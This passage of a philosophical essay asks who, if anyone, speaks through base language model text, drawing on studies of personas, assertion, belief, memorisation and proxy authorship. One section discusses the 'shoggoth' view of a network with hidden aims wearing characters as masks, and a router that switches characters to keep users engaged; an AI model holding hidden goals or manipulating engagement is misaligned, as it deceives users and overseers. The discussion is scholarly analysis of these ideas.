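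These replies seem to answer the objection that the processing is spread across different places. Base models don't require this anyway, since a person can generate a whole text with a small one on a single laptop. Birch's remark about the written record is a stronger objection. When models played twenty questions, their regenerated answers gave no sign that they had settled on a secret answer. Only the thread so far and a rule for extending it last from one post to the next. An online shopping cart needs little more than that to be real, because it only has to hold items. But the cart isn't a party to the sale, so a customer whose parcel doesn't arrive seeks a refund from Amazon. A simulated writer might likewise be real without being the speaker.

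### The Assistant and President Kennedy

A simulated writer comes closest to having a real hearer when a base model continues a scripted dialogue with a user. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 example in which Amanda Askell and colleagues began the script with fourteen sample conversations where a character labelled "Assistant" behaves helpfully. These conversations are enough to make a helpful reply to the user's question the most probable next turn.

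Unlike Holmes, this character can respond to a reader's objections. If it says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user can ask how it knows, or insist on Sydney, and the character will probably give a reason or back down. This is much of what answering for a statement involves. The exchange also meets Keeling and Street's requirement, since the user and the model keep it going together.

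A chat program that uses a base model has to cut the text off when the Assistant's turn ends, because otherwise the model goes on to write the user's next turn, perhaps a thank-you and a question about Melbourne. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* argues that this predicted user is as much a persona as the assistant. Nobody would say that the real user had asked about Melbourne. If the user's label and a style that fits it don't make those words the user's, then a label and a fitting style can't by themselves make the previous turn the words of somebody called the Assistant.

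*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes a Twitter exchange in which Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, argued about whether the Assistant is special. Chalmers maintained that Claude "realizes" the Assistant and does not role-play it. Lindsey asked about a transcript in which a figure labelled "John F. Kennedy" says he was born in 1917. It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, and if it realizes only its conception of Kennedy, that sounds a lot like role-play. Lindsey then suggested two things that might set the Assistant apart.

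Post-training adjusts only the Assistant's turns. A base model has had no post-training, and there is some evidence that the two kinds of model behave differently. Marks and colleagues had models complete a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task that Claude likes and one that it dislikes. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to the task it likes, even though the words were the user's. Its base version typically gave each side of the coin a probability of about 50%.

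*What would it mean if assistants are privileged* quotes a second comparison, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which used a method for translating a network's activations into words. In the prompt, a user says they took either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and the pain is gone. Before the end of the user's message, the method translated the post-trained model's activations into words such as "safe" for the smaller dose and "dangerous" for the larger. For both doses, it translated the base model's activations into "pain", "now" and "feels". This is only one prompt, but the result fits the idea that the base model was following the user's sentence without yet preparing an assistant's response.

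Lindsey also suggested that the Assistant has only ever been the model's construct, so there is no original for the model to get wrong. This can hold for a base model, but it holds for oldcrust52 too. It distinguishes invented figures from historical ones, but doesn't distinguish the Assistant from other invented figures.

The separation does affect the word "I". If the "I" in "I was born in 1917" refers to Kennedy, the sentence is true, but he didn't say it. If it refers to some new entity that the transcript created, that entity has said something false about itself. It is sensible to treat the sentence as we would in a historical novel, where Kennedy says it in the story and a reader may learn his year of birth. There is no real person like Kennedy for the Assistant's "I" to refer to instead, which removes one obstacle to treating the Assistant as a speaker but doesn't show that there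 is a speaker for the word to refer to.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* contrasts a simulated Kennedy with a character who claims to be an AI answering questions. If Kennedy tries to phone Jacqueline or sign a cheque, nothing happens, whereas the AI character finds users and questions. The Assistant is therefore a far more workable self-model. Much of the argument concerns models that act and then learn from the results, which plain pretraining doesn't involve. But large base models were also trained on a lot of text about language models, so a prompted Assistant's remarks about itself can be true more often than Kennedy's. Like statements in a well-researched novel, these remarks can be true whether or not they have a speaker.

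The Assistant can keep some promises but not others. If it promises to answer in Spanish from now on, the promise stays in the text, and later turns will probably be in Spanish. It can just as fluently promise to remind the user about the dentist at nine tomorrow, but with only a base model and a sampling loop, nothing will be running at nine. If the user misses the appointment and returns to the transcript to complain, the next turn will most likely be an apology.

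## Could the network itself be the speaker?

The network is a better candidate than oldcrust52 in one respect, because it exists outside the text. The file of parameters that produced the advice about the starter will still be on the disk tomorrow. A reader who ruined a starter by following the advice could go back to that file, but it is less clear that the network had told the reader anything.

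### What it takes to assert

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for anything that can assert. It must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. The second requirement rests on the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

They argue that base models fail the requirement about description. A function here is an effect that explains why a thing exists or has its form. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A base model's sentences are often true, but pretraining adjusted the model's parameters only to improve its predictions of text. On this view, the function of "No, it's just hungry" is to be a probable reply.

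*Chatting with Bots*, by the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, explains what Butlin and Viebahn mean by sanctions. A speaker can be sanctioned only if other people keep track of how credible it has been, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. To show why the last condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its record and it responds, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that the button punishes it. The paper reports their suggestion that a system with something to lose would probably have to be conscious, or care about itself or its surroundings.

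A base model does worse than the thermometer because it has no button. Its training compared its predictions with finished text, never with anyone's judgment of its reliability. If marta_k replies that the starter went mouldy, her complaint makes an apology more likely on that page but doesn't affect how the model continues the next one. Keeping a record of the model's reliability would also be awkward, because readers would need a separate record for each kind of text. A network that continues chemistry textbooks accurately may continue horoscopes just as convincingly.

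Butlin and Viebahn's requirement still allows an anonymous poster who will never log in again, and so has no reputation to lose, to assert things. The requirement concerns what a speaker is capable of, and people can sanction the poster in the rest of life. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the related claim that someone who publicly asserts something should stake some reputation on it.

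### Predicting facts and stating them

Much of the training corpus is true, and a network can hardly predict it well without encoding facts. If training kept the parameters that encode the boiling point of water because they helped predict textbooks, it kept them partly because water does boil at that temperature. Truth therefore seems to partly explain the network's output.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the states of a base model are not beliefs, because falsehood alone is no defect in them. A false belief is defective even if it is useful, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. They grant that a base model may contain a model of the world, and that it may be accurate. But if a simpler, inaccurate model of the world predicted the text better, that model would be doing exactly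 what pretraining requires.

The difference matters wherever people repeat a mistake. Suppose that on old trivia pages, "The only man-made structure visible from the Moon is" continues with "the Great Wall of China" nine times out of ten. Training pushes the network towards giving that continuation a probability of 0.9, whether or not the claim is true. The network may predict best if it represents both that the claim is false and what sort of page repeats it, so the point about tracking facts is partly right. But Butlin and Viebahn's requirement concerns outputs. Similarly, someone who makes replicas of maps from 1650 has to know both the actual coastline and the errors a mapmaker of that time would have made, but a customer can't fault the replica for reproducing an error such as showing California as an island.

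Hofweber and colleagues allow several ways for a language model to acquire truth as a standard. Human raters may reward truthful answers during post-training, or developers may select the pretraining text for its truth. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can only reward what they believe, so one could object that a corpus has much the same connection to truth, since people mostly write what they believe. But raters can mark an answer down because they think it false, while pretraining rewards correct prediction equally whether the text is a lie, a joke or a sincere report.

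The answer therefore depends on the training data. The case for a descriptive function is stronger for the single-stage models trained on questions and answers derived from Wikipedia than for davinci-002, if their developers chose that material for its accuracy. However, these models still have nothing to lose when an answer is wrong.

A thing can also get a function from how people use it, as a stone does when someone uses it as a paperweight. A programmer who uses a base model to fill in missing postcodes wants correct ones, and will stop using it if they are wrong. But the output then describes addresses because of the programmer's purposes, so the speaker could be the programmer rather than the network.

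### The toddler's report

Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to sort everything into asserters and non-asserters. In their example, a toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!" She may understand little about zoos, and she has no reputation for honesty to protect, yet she seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots do it too. Chatbots meet only some of the conditions on sanctions, which Williams and Bayne take as a sign of an in-between case.

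Part of the evidence in *Chatting with Bots* might carry over to base models. The paper cites researchers who studied two LLaMA models and found directions in the activations that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activations along these directions made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. Other researchers found states that seem to stand for a task, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt the task by altering them. Williams and Bayne suggest that such states play some of the roles of beliefs and intentions.

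The rest of their case fits assistants better than base models, because it relies on post-training that gives the output the function of informing, and on chatbots defending, explaining and retracting what they have said. A base model can also produce a retraction, but as the next thing some character would say.

The toddler also has a day to report. If her grandmother asks again at bedtime, she will probably still say the zoo, because that is where she went. A base model that continues "What did you do today?" may produce the zoo in one run and the dentist in another, and neither answer is even a clumsy attempt to report a particular day. A toddler who is told that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur can remember this when she sees the next picture, whereas a correction in the prompt doesn't change the network's parameters.

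Williams and Bayne also find it plausible that chatbots implicitly encode the norms of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) offers some support from Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is". Its experiment covers four utterances and 12 situations, and compares language models' judgments about what a woman called Robin may say with the predictions of several rules. The rule that probably fits best is that Robin may say only what she believes when she is asserting, rather than reading aloud or teasing. So the models seem to represent a norm of assertion. But they apply it to Robin, and representing a norm doesn't make the network subject to it, just as knowing the offside rule doesn't make a referee subject to it.

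### One claim on two websites

People who sincerely assert something express a belief, so it matters whether the network has beliefs. Interpretationism is the theory most favourable to the view that it does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a version in which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Keeling and Street applied a similar theory to characters, but it can also be applied to the network.

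*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains how an interpretationist works out what a system thinks. The system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. One challenge the paper raises is what actions a language model can perform. A base model only produces a list of probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the theory in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. In one field, the decision was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order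 80% to 95% of the time. These models behaved as if they had a degree of belief about each case.

The test asks models to answer questions and follow stated decision rules, which a base model does only when the text makes it likely. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can shift as it reasons, so it may be better to attribute the belief to one running instance than to the model in general. This problem is worse for base models, because the answer depends on who seems to be answering.

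Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read the strength of a belief, or credence, directly from a network's probabilities. Someone asks the model whether a claim p is true, and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". The ways of disagreeing are added up too. Then

credence in p = probability of agreeing / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

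Dividing by the sum excludes replies that do neither, such as a change of subject. In practice, the words "yes" and "no" alone may give a good enough estimate.

Suppose the claim is that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. The question appears first on a page of questions and answers in an encyclopedia, and then on a forum for people who think that a film studio faked the landing. A base model might give these probabilities:

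| Where the question appears | Agreeing | Disagreeing | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Conspiracy forum | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

A network may accurately predict that one website will affirm the moon landing and another will call it a hoax. If its probabilities measured what it believes, it would be nearly certain of the landing on the first website and nearly certain of a hoax on the second. Asking the question without a website isn't neutral either, because "Is it the case that" is the language of philosophy papers and exam questions, and the network will predict what the people who write those would put next. Averaging over many websites would roughly measure how common each opinion is in the corpus.

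Hofweber and colleagues would not be troubled by this, because they define the number for any language model but deny that it measures belief in a base model. They also use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to show how aiming at truth differs from modelling text. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial. The inaccuracy of these credences can be measured by the sum of their squared distances from the truth, which is 1 for the true statement and 0 for the false one. The total is 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower those totals to 0.405 and 0.605, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to change.

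People contradict one another, so their answers in the corpus might be "yes" to a claim 70% of the time and to its denial 60% of the time. If a base model matched these frequencies, changing its probabilities of "yes" to 55% and 45%, so that they sum to 100%, would raise its average log loss from 0.61 to 0.66 on the claim and from 0.67 to 0.72 on the denial. Further pretraining would undo this change.

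Someone who thinks the network is the speaker might look for its beliefs in what it represents internally, rather than in its answers. Maia-2, a chess network, represented threats even when it predicted the move of a beginner who would miss them, and a base model may likewise represent the Moon landing as real while it continues the forum post. That could be a stable belief, or something close to one, but the post doesn't express it. The post isn't a lie either, because a liar intends somebody to believe what the liar thinks is false.

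An interpretationist could instead say that the network wants to predict text and has millions of beliefs about what people write. This explains its behaviour on both websites, but it explains little that "it was trained to predict text" doesn't, since the supposed desire never leads the network to do anything except give probabilities. Even if we grant the desire, the network's opinion is the list of probabilities rather than the word drawn from it. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and somebody then rolls dice to choose between "rain" and "dry" and gets "dry", the forecaster hasn't said that it will be dry.

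### The coin and the cat poem

In the coin experiment by Marks and colleagues, the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to a task it likes, and its base version did not. In one example, heads means the assistant must calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails means it must write a program that plans the poisoning of a city's water supply. The post-trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

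They then made 50 versions of the message by pairing each of five tasks that Claude likes with each of five that it dislikes and assigning heads and tails both ways, so that a tendency to write "heads" couldn't explain the result. For each version, they rescaled the probabilities of the two outcomes to add up to 1. The difference between the two models appeared across the set, with the base model typically near 50%.

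No character in the message controls the coin, so post-training evidently biased the network's output even when the assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues list several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict that events go the way the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. Only the first explanation clearly attributes a preference to the network rather than to a character.

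The base model's result of about 50% is the right prediction for a fair coin, and it shows that the model doesn't share Claude's tastes in tasks. But a base model with some other preference, such as for short documents or rhyme, would also score 50% here. Anyone searching for such a preference would also have to know how people write, to avoid mistaking a learned pattern for a preference. For example, a man in a story who stakes his farm on a coin toss may usually lose, and a network that makes him lose has only learned this about stories.

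When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the format of a conversation, it closed a quotation mark instead of writing a poem. It then continued with the settings from the end of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file in which programmers combine code and notes, including the Python version. Šekrst measured a similar effect in a small model, OLMo 2 1B. Between 31% and 34% of the post-trained versions' continuations contained an AI that spoke of itself in the first person when the chat format was used, compared with 5% to 7% without it.

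Marks and colleagues count the notebook as evidence against an agent that pursues its own goals behind every text. Without the assistant, the model produced the end of a file, though one might have hoped to hear the base model's own voice. The exceptions they report again involve post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when asked to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, although nothing marked the list as part of a conversation.

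Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found another difference in how confidently models continue their own text. They measured entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy when it read its own answers to 20 prompts than when it read other models' answers. Its base version showed almost no gap, but it was reading the post-trained version's answers rather than its own. The base version of Olmo 3 32B was tested on text it had generated itself and also showed no gap. In Olmo 3 the gap appeared after instruction tuning, and at that stage only in the assistant's turns.

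They also gave models open-ended prompts and checked when the topic of the reply became predictable. With post-trained models, the topic was largely predictable before the first word, but with base models it was not. A speaker in Grice's sense usually has something to get across before choosing the words. The base models' results give no sign of this, although a post-trained model's topic might be predictable early only because it has fewer likely topics.

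### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether a model contains agency that belongs to no character. At one end, the shoggoth view, named after an alien monster, holds that the network has aims of its own and wears its characters as masks. At the other end, the network resembles an operating system, which runs the characters but has no aims. An intermediate view is that a simple mechanism, called a router, selects which character appears. If post-training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, a router might switch to whichever character held their attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

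The range of views is meant for assistants. For base models, Marks and colleagues treat the operating-system view as the usual one, and in a footnote they set aside the extreme view that a base model is already an agent using prediction for its own ends. The router has a rough counterpart in pretraining, since a base model also gives some writers more weight than others. But the weight depends on how well each writer fits the text, and pretraining doesn't reward any further goal that the weighting might serve.

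One character could perhaps take over a base model and play all the others. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* calls this unlikely, because the character would have to model the others well enough for the loss to keep falling, and training probably wouldn't favour this. Like janus's argument against a hidden role-player, this argument is about what pretraining rewards, so it can't show what a particular network contains.

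Even a shoggoth, a network with hidden aims, would not be the speaker of most of its text. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor who makes Hamlet say that actors should be paid more. The actor is using the part to tell the audience something. During the rest of the play, the actor is still on stage and still has private wishes, but doesn't assert Hamlet's lines. Similarly, a shoggoth would mean the advice to marta_k only if it produced that advice to get a reader to believe it.

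### When the "I" is a language model

Base models sometimes produce text that seems to be about themselves. According to janus, GPT-3 sometimes infers that it is GPT-2, its predecessor, when its text starts to loop. *impressions from base gpt 4*, a collection of informal notes by janus, describes stronger cases with the base version of GPT-4. The text would begin to describe itself and Loom, the program janus used to generate several continuations and choose among them. Fairly often, the text also scolded the user for letting it become incoherent, and then ended.

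These notes are hard to check because janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the outputs. janus also picked the continuations by hand, usually from four at a time, and acknowledges that choosing interesting and consistent text often favours such passages.

In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus's explanation is that a good predictor can tell from a text's flaws that a machine is writing. The wrong name in the GPT-3 case supports this. GPT-3's training text could discuss GPT-2 but not GPT-3 itself, so GPT-2 was the obvious machine to suspect. A network with inner access to its own identity would have no reason to make this mistake. Evidence also suggests that base models respond to how predictable a text has been. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B in a way that favoured likely tokens, the model's entropy fell as the text went on.

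The rival explanation is that the training data contains chatbots talking about themselves. Šekrst compared Pythia, whose corpus predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, with OLMo 2, whose corpus includes some. Of 42,500 continuations by a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, only 62 had an "I" that called itself an AI, and on inspection all of them were accidental. The base version of OLMo 2 1B did this 765 times during its training, and 74% of the cases came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was just a question such as "Are you conscious?", the rate was 0.8%. Far more continuations, 29%, referred to AIs in the third person.

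OLMo 2 had thus learned how chatbots in stories talk without learning to use "I" for itself. The two models also differ in size and amount of training text, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a base model that gives its own name when asked directly may be repeating a transcript. Transcripts of modern assistants can't explain the GPT-3 case, though, because GPT-3 predates them.

If models infer that a machine is writing, self-naming should become more common as a text deteriorates, and it should occur in essays as well as dialogues. If they copy transcripts, it should cluster in conversations and use stock phrases, regardless of the text's quality. Both explanations could be true, but of different models or passages. Šekrst's models are far smaller than GPT-4, so they may be too weak to make the inference janus describes.

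According to Šekrst, a statement about oneself is evidence of what it reports only if its "I" refers to the system that produced it and the reported state helped to cause the statement. A sentence that correctly attributes a loop to a machine may pass the causal test, because the loop helped to produce the sentence. It is less clear that "I" refers to the network. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that the base version of Llama 3 8B could barely, if at all, distinguish its own text from text by people. When length was a clue, it mistook the shorter text for its own. If someone pasted another model's loop into GPT-3's prompt, GPT-3 would probably continue with the same sentence.

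## Do the people behind the text speak through it?

The network may mean nothing by "No, it's just hungry", but people wrote the forum posts from which it learned to produce such a reply, and someone typed the prompt. These people clearly have intentions and can take responsibility for what they write, but it is less clear that the continuation is something they said.

### When a model repeats someone's words

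A writer in the training data has the best claim to be the speaker when the model reproduces a long passage of their work exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Given only the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, the base model Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the book. This was exceptional, since on average the model had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences they sampled from the large collection of pirated books that includes the novel.

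A short match is weak evidence of copying. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the base model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training data ended. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. It also did so for about 1.84% of the later passages, which it could not have memorised, so ordinary predictability would account for roughly a quarter of the apparent copying. Over 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the later ones. A continuation may therefore share ten words with a writer's text without that writer having influenced it.

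Suppose a continuation does copy a longer reply from memory. In 2009, a baker called hilda_r answered a question about somebody's rye starter: "No, it's just hungry. A starter that has run out of food smells of nail varnish remover." The model now produces both sentences under marta_k's question. Her "it" meant the rye starter, so hilda_r never said that marta_k's starter was hungry. But her second sentence is about starters in general, and she wrote it for anyone who might find the page. Someone who reads the copy gets her claim in her words, without her name. Here hilda_r has a good claim to be both author and principal, with the network as animator, although a reader who wanted to complain would look for oldcrust52.

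With other speech acts, copying the words does not copy the act. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three models, including the base version of Olmo 3 32B, with their training data. Given an empty prompt, the models mostly copied licences, code and templates that occur many times there. A programmer who attaches a licence to a program permits other people to use it. The lawyer who drafted the standard wording gave no such permission, and nobody gives it when Olmo 3 produces the wording with no program attached.

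### From a paraphrase to a new sentence

Models also reproduce passages with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that 1.42% of the Wikipedia sequences they tested on OLMo 2 32B were extractable word for word, and 2.57% when they allowed for a few changed tokens. They measured closeness by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other.

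That measure doesn't track what a writer said. Deleting "not" from "Do not throw it away" is a tiny change that reverses the advice. "It wants feeding, that's all" shares almost no words with hilda_r's first sentence but gives much the same diagnosis. If a friend passed it on as "Hilda said it wants feeding", the report would be true, because people can report what somebody said without repeating the words.

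A report of what hilda_r said also has to depend on her words. If ten thousand bakers have written that a smelly starter needs food, the model would probably produce the same advice without her post. Bakers do say this, but the continuation is no more hilda_r's statement than any other baker's. So we can't truthfully say "This is what that person said" if the text doesn't preserve the content of anything the person wrote, or if it would have been much the same without their words.

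A person's words still count as theirs here when the model learned them from someone else's quotation. In the study of 200 books, Phi 4's developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce a line of Barack Obama's that one of the books quotes, probably because many web pages quote it too.

Most continuations copy only short stretches of the training data. When Barmina and colleagues prompted their models with ordinary sentences, the longest stretch that a continuation shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens. At most 3 continuations in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. Many of the shorter complete copies were phrases like "Thank you!", which belong to nobody in particular.

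A sentence can even consist of copied pieces without being anyone's statement. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches a model's full training data for exact matches with the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the method with a model's biography of the singer Celine Dion. The search finds "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song" as separate matches. The tool keeps the longest matches it can find, so apparently no document contains the two pieces together. Somebody wrote each piece, but neither piece states that Dion won the contest.

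The people who wrote the training text could speak together through the model only if they had some procedure for speaking as a group. A jury gives a verdict because its members vote and a foreman announces the result. The description of GPT-3 as "only us speaking" suggests that the writers do speak together, and Willison (2024) quotes a similar remark about assistants by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that asking one a question is like asking the average person who labelled its training data. But if 70% of bakers would feed the starter and 30% would throw it out, they haven't jointly recommended feeding it, and a random draw that produces "Throw" doesn't turn the minority's view into everyone's.

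### Proxy assertion

The person who prompts the model or publishes its text might speak through it in another way. In proxy assertion, one party asserts something using words that another party produces. A government does this through a spokesperson, as does a politician who signs a ghostwritten article.

*Chatting with Bots* credits the philosopher Philip Nickel with first applying the idea to machines, in 2013. In Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She does the talking in the shop, but he makes the request and is responsible for it. Nickel thinks responsibility for a machine's speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

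Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, but they distinguish two kinds. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion. A spokesperson who is free to decide how to answer also makes assertions about what the employer thinks, and so must have the abilities that any asserter needs. Butlin and Viebahn deny that a base model can assert, so on their view it can't be this second kind of spokesperson.

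A base model isn't much like someone reading a script either. A script is written before it is read out, and whoever issued it usually knows what it contains, but nobody knows what a continuation will contain until the program samples it. The ghostwriter is a closer comparison, because the politician can read the draft before signing it. But a ghostwriter tries to find out what the politician thinks, while a base model continues the prompt, which may reveal nothing about what the person who typed it thinks.

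*Chatting with Bots* also discusses Green and Michel, who describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, so it is the principal even if no officer reads a particular notice. Williams and Bayne object that this account covers only systems that speak for a person or organisation. They cite Ori Freiman's point that a typical chatbot conversation has no clear principal, because no human is directly involved in generating the words. This objection has some weight against a general theory of chatbots, but it fits base models well, because much of their text does seem to lack a principal.

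Freiman and Boaz Miller have also argued that if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should be one when a computer makes it too. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that people who assert things normally give their word. Giving one's word takes a kind of respect for what the listener is trying to find out, which Almotahari thinks current models cannot have. Yet if the gate number is wrong, passengers will complain to the airport or the airline whether an employee or a computer announced it, so the airport may have made an assertion even if the computer made none.

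### Who fills Goffman's roles

Petra, who runs a website for home bakers, types the top of the baking thread into a base model and samples the reply to marta_k. Who fills Goffman's three roles depends on what happens next.

| What happens | Animator | Author | Principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reads the reply | Network and sampling program | Vacant | Vacant |
| Petra reads it | Network and sampling program | Vacant | Vacant |
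| Petra picks it from ten replies and posts it under her name | Network and program, then Petra | Petra, in part | Petra |
| A script posts it on her site unread | Network, program and script | Vacant | Petra, if the site presents it as advice |

Petra may read the reply, believe it and feed her own starter, but she hasn't told anyone anything. When she posts it under her name, other bakers can ask her how she knows, and she can't excuse herself by saying the words came from a model.

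Petra is also partly the author, because she chose this reply over nine others for what it says. Choosing one of n equally likely options contributes log₂ n bits, so choosing one reply out of ten contributes about 3.3. If she instead chose from ten options at each of the reply's 14 words, she would contribute about 46.5 bits and would be close to writing it herself. Users of janus's program Loom can make choices anywhere in this range because they set both the number and length of the continuations it generates, as *preface to simulacra and simulators* explains.

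The script resembles the police department's system, but Petra takes a greater risk. A traffic fine can contain only a few kinds of mistake, while a base model might recommend bleach or add a thank-you from marta_k. Like the bank with its automatic letters, she will have to answer for bad advice even though she didn't intend any particular sentence.

People can publish a text without endorsing it. One collection of GPT-3 samples, listed on Ecosyste.ms, carries a notice that the texts are "completely unedited and uncurated" and may be offensive. Whoever posted the collection asserts that GPT-3 produced the texts, but doesn't assert the claims in them. If Petra's script put a similar notice above each reply, she would have a good case that she isn't the principal.

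*LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that a sentence from a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and that publishing it doesn't make it the publisher's testimony, because readers want to follow up the thinking behind a statement and the publisher may have done none. But according to the essay, people who publish such text as their own still can't disown it when it turns out false. Goffman's roles make these claims compatible, because Petra can be the principal of a sentence whose reasoning she never did. The essay also acknowledges that its objection weakens the more a publisher changes the text.

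The same responsibility applies in academic publishing. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics* says that authors must answer for the assertions in their papers, not just for having used AI.

### The GPT-3 passages in *Simulators*

janus's essay contains a real example. janus had wanted to avoid writing all of it by hand, so gave GPT-3 an early outline and inserted parts of the resulting prose into the published essay, in a distinct style that marks them as GPT-3's. janus also published the outline, the raw prose for *Simulators* and some figures on how much selection went into it.

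The figures are 196.82 bits of selection over 1,455 tokens. If these are bits in the sense above, they equal about 59 choices of one option from ten, or one every 25 tokens. So janus steered the prose often, but left most of the wording to the model.

janus had already noted in the outline that GPT is not an agent, has no coherent overall goal, and can tell stories about characters whose goals conflict. GPT-3 turned these notes into a paragraph on why GPT is "hardly a proper agent". It added a comparison to an agnostic politician who can argue for hardline beliefs and just as easily for the other side. janus kept the comparison but changed "demos" to "demonstrates" and "oppo party" to "opposing party".

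janus seems to be the principal of these passages. Marking them as GPT-3's works a little like quotation marks, and people often quote things they don't accept. But janus uses the passages to advance the argument, as a writer might let a well-put quotation make a point. If the politician is a bad comparison, critics can fairly blame janus for it.

The role of author is divided. *Authorship Without Writing*, by Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, likens people who use language models to a research team's senior author, who may direct a paper and vouch for it without writing the words. janus directed these passages, but the comparison with a politician came from sampling, and janus contributed to it by recognising that it was worth keeping.

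### Adoption after the fact

All this may show only that people can use a continuation once it exists. *Chatting with Bots* describes ants that happen to spell "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. If a traveller photographs the sentence and sends it to a friend who wants to know the capital, the traveller has asserted that it is N'djamena. The ants haven't asserted anything, and the sentence had no speaker before the traveller used it.

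Petra's ten replies make the objection harder to answer. The model produced all ten in the same way from the same prompt, and nine of them never had a speaker. Nothing set the tenth apart when the program sampled it, so it had no speaker then either. By posting it, Petra performed a new speech act with words that nobody had yet said.

This seems right about Petra, who typed the top of a forum page to see what would follow and would have been just as interested in a reply that began with "Throw". But janus already held that GPT is not an agent and meant to tell readers so. The outline was a draft of that statement, and janus used GPT-3 to help finish it, as an employer might tell a secretary to turn down an invitation politely. If GPT-3 had produced a paragraph arguing that GPT is an agent, janus would presumably have thrown it away. So janus had begun the speech act of making the outline's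 claims before GPT-3 produced any text.

The reply covers only what the person already meant to say. It doesn't cover the politician, which janus adopted after seeing it. It also doesn't cover most prompts that people write to explore what a model will do, or a story whose ending the writer hopes to discover.

Petra's script is unusual because she accepts responsibility before the words exist, like someone who signs a blank cheque. The objection about timing therefore doesn't apply, and each reply has a principal from the moment the script posts it. But her commitment comes from the arrangement to publish, so the same reply from the same network would have committed her to nothing if the website had been down when it was sampled.

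Even in janus's case, the speech act was unfinished when GPT-3 produced the prose. If janus had then abandoned the essay, the paragraph would have been like a letter that the secretary typed but the employer never sent. It would have expressed something janus thought, but janus would not have told anyone.

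## If nobody is speaking, does the text still mean anything?

Petra threw away nine of her ten replies, so nobody said them. Suppose one of the nine was "Sourdough contains both yeast and bacteria." This sentence seems to be true, and calling it meaningless would be odd. But if words get their meaning from whoever speaks them, a sentence that nobody said has no meaning.

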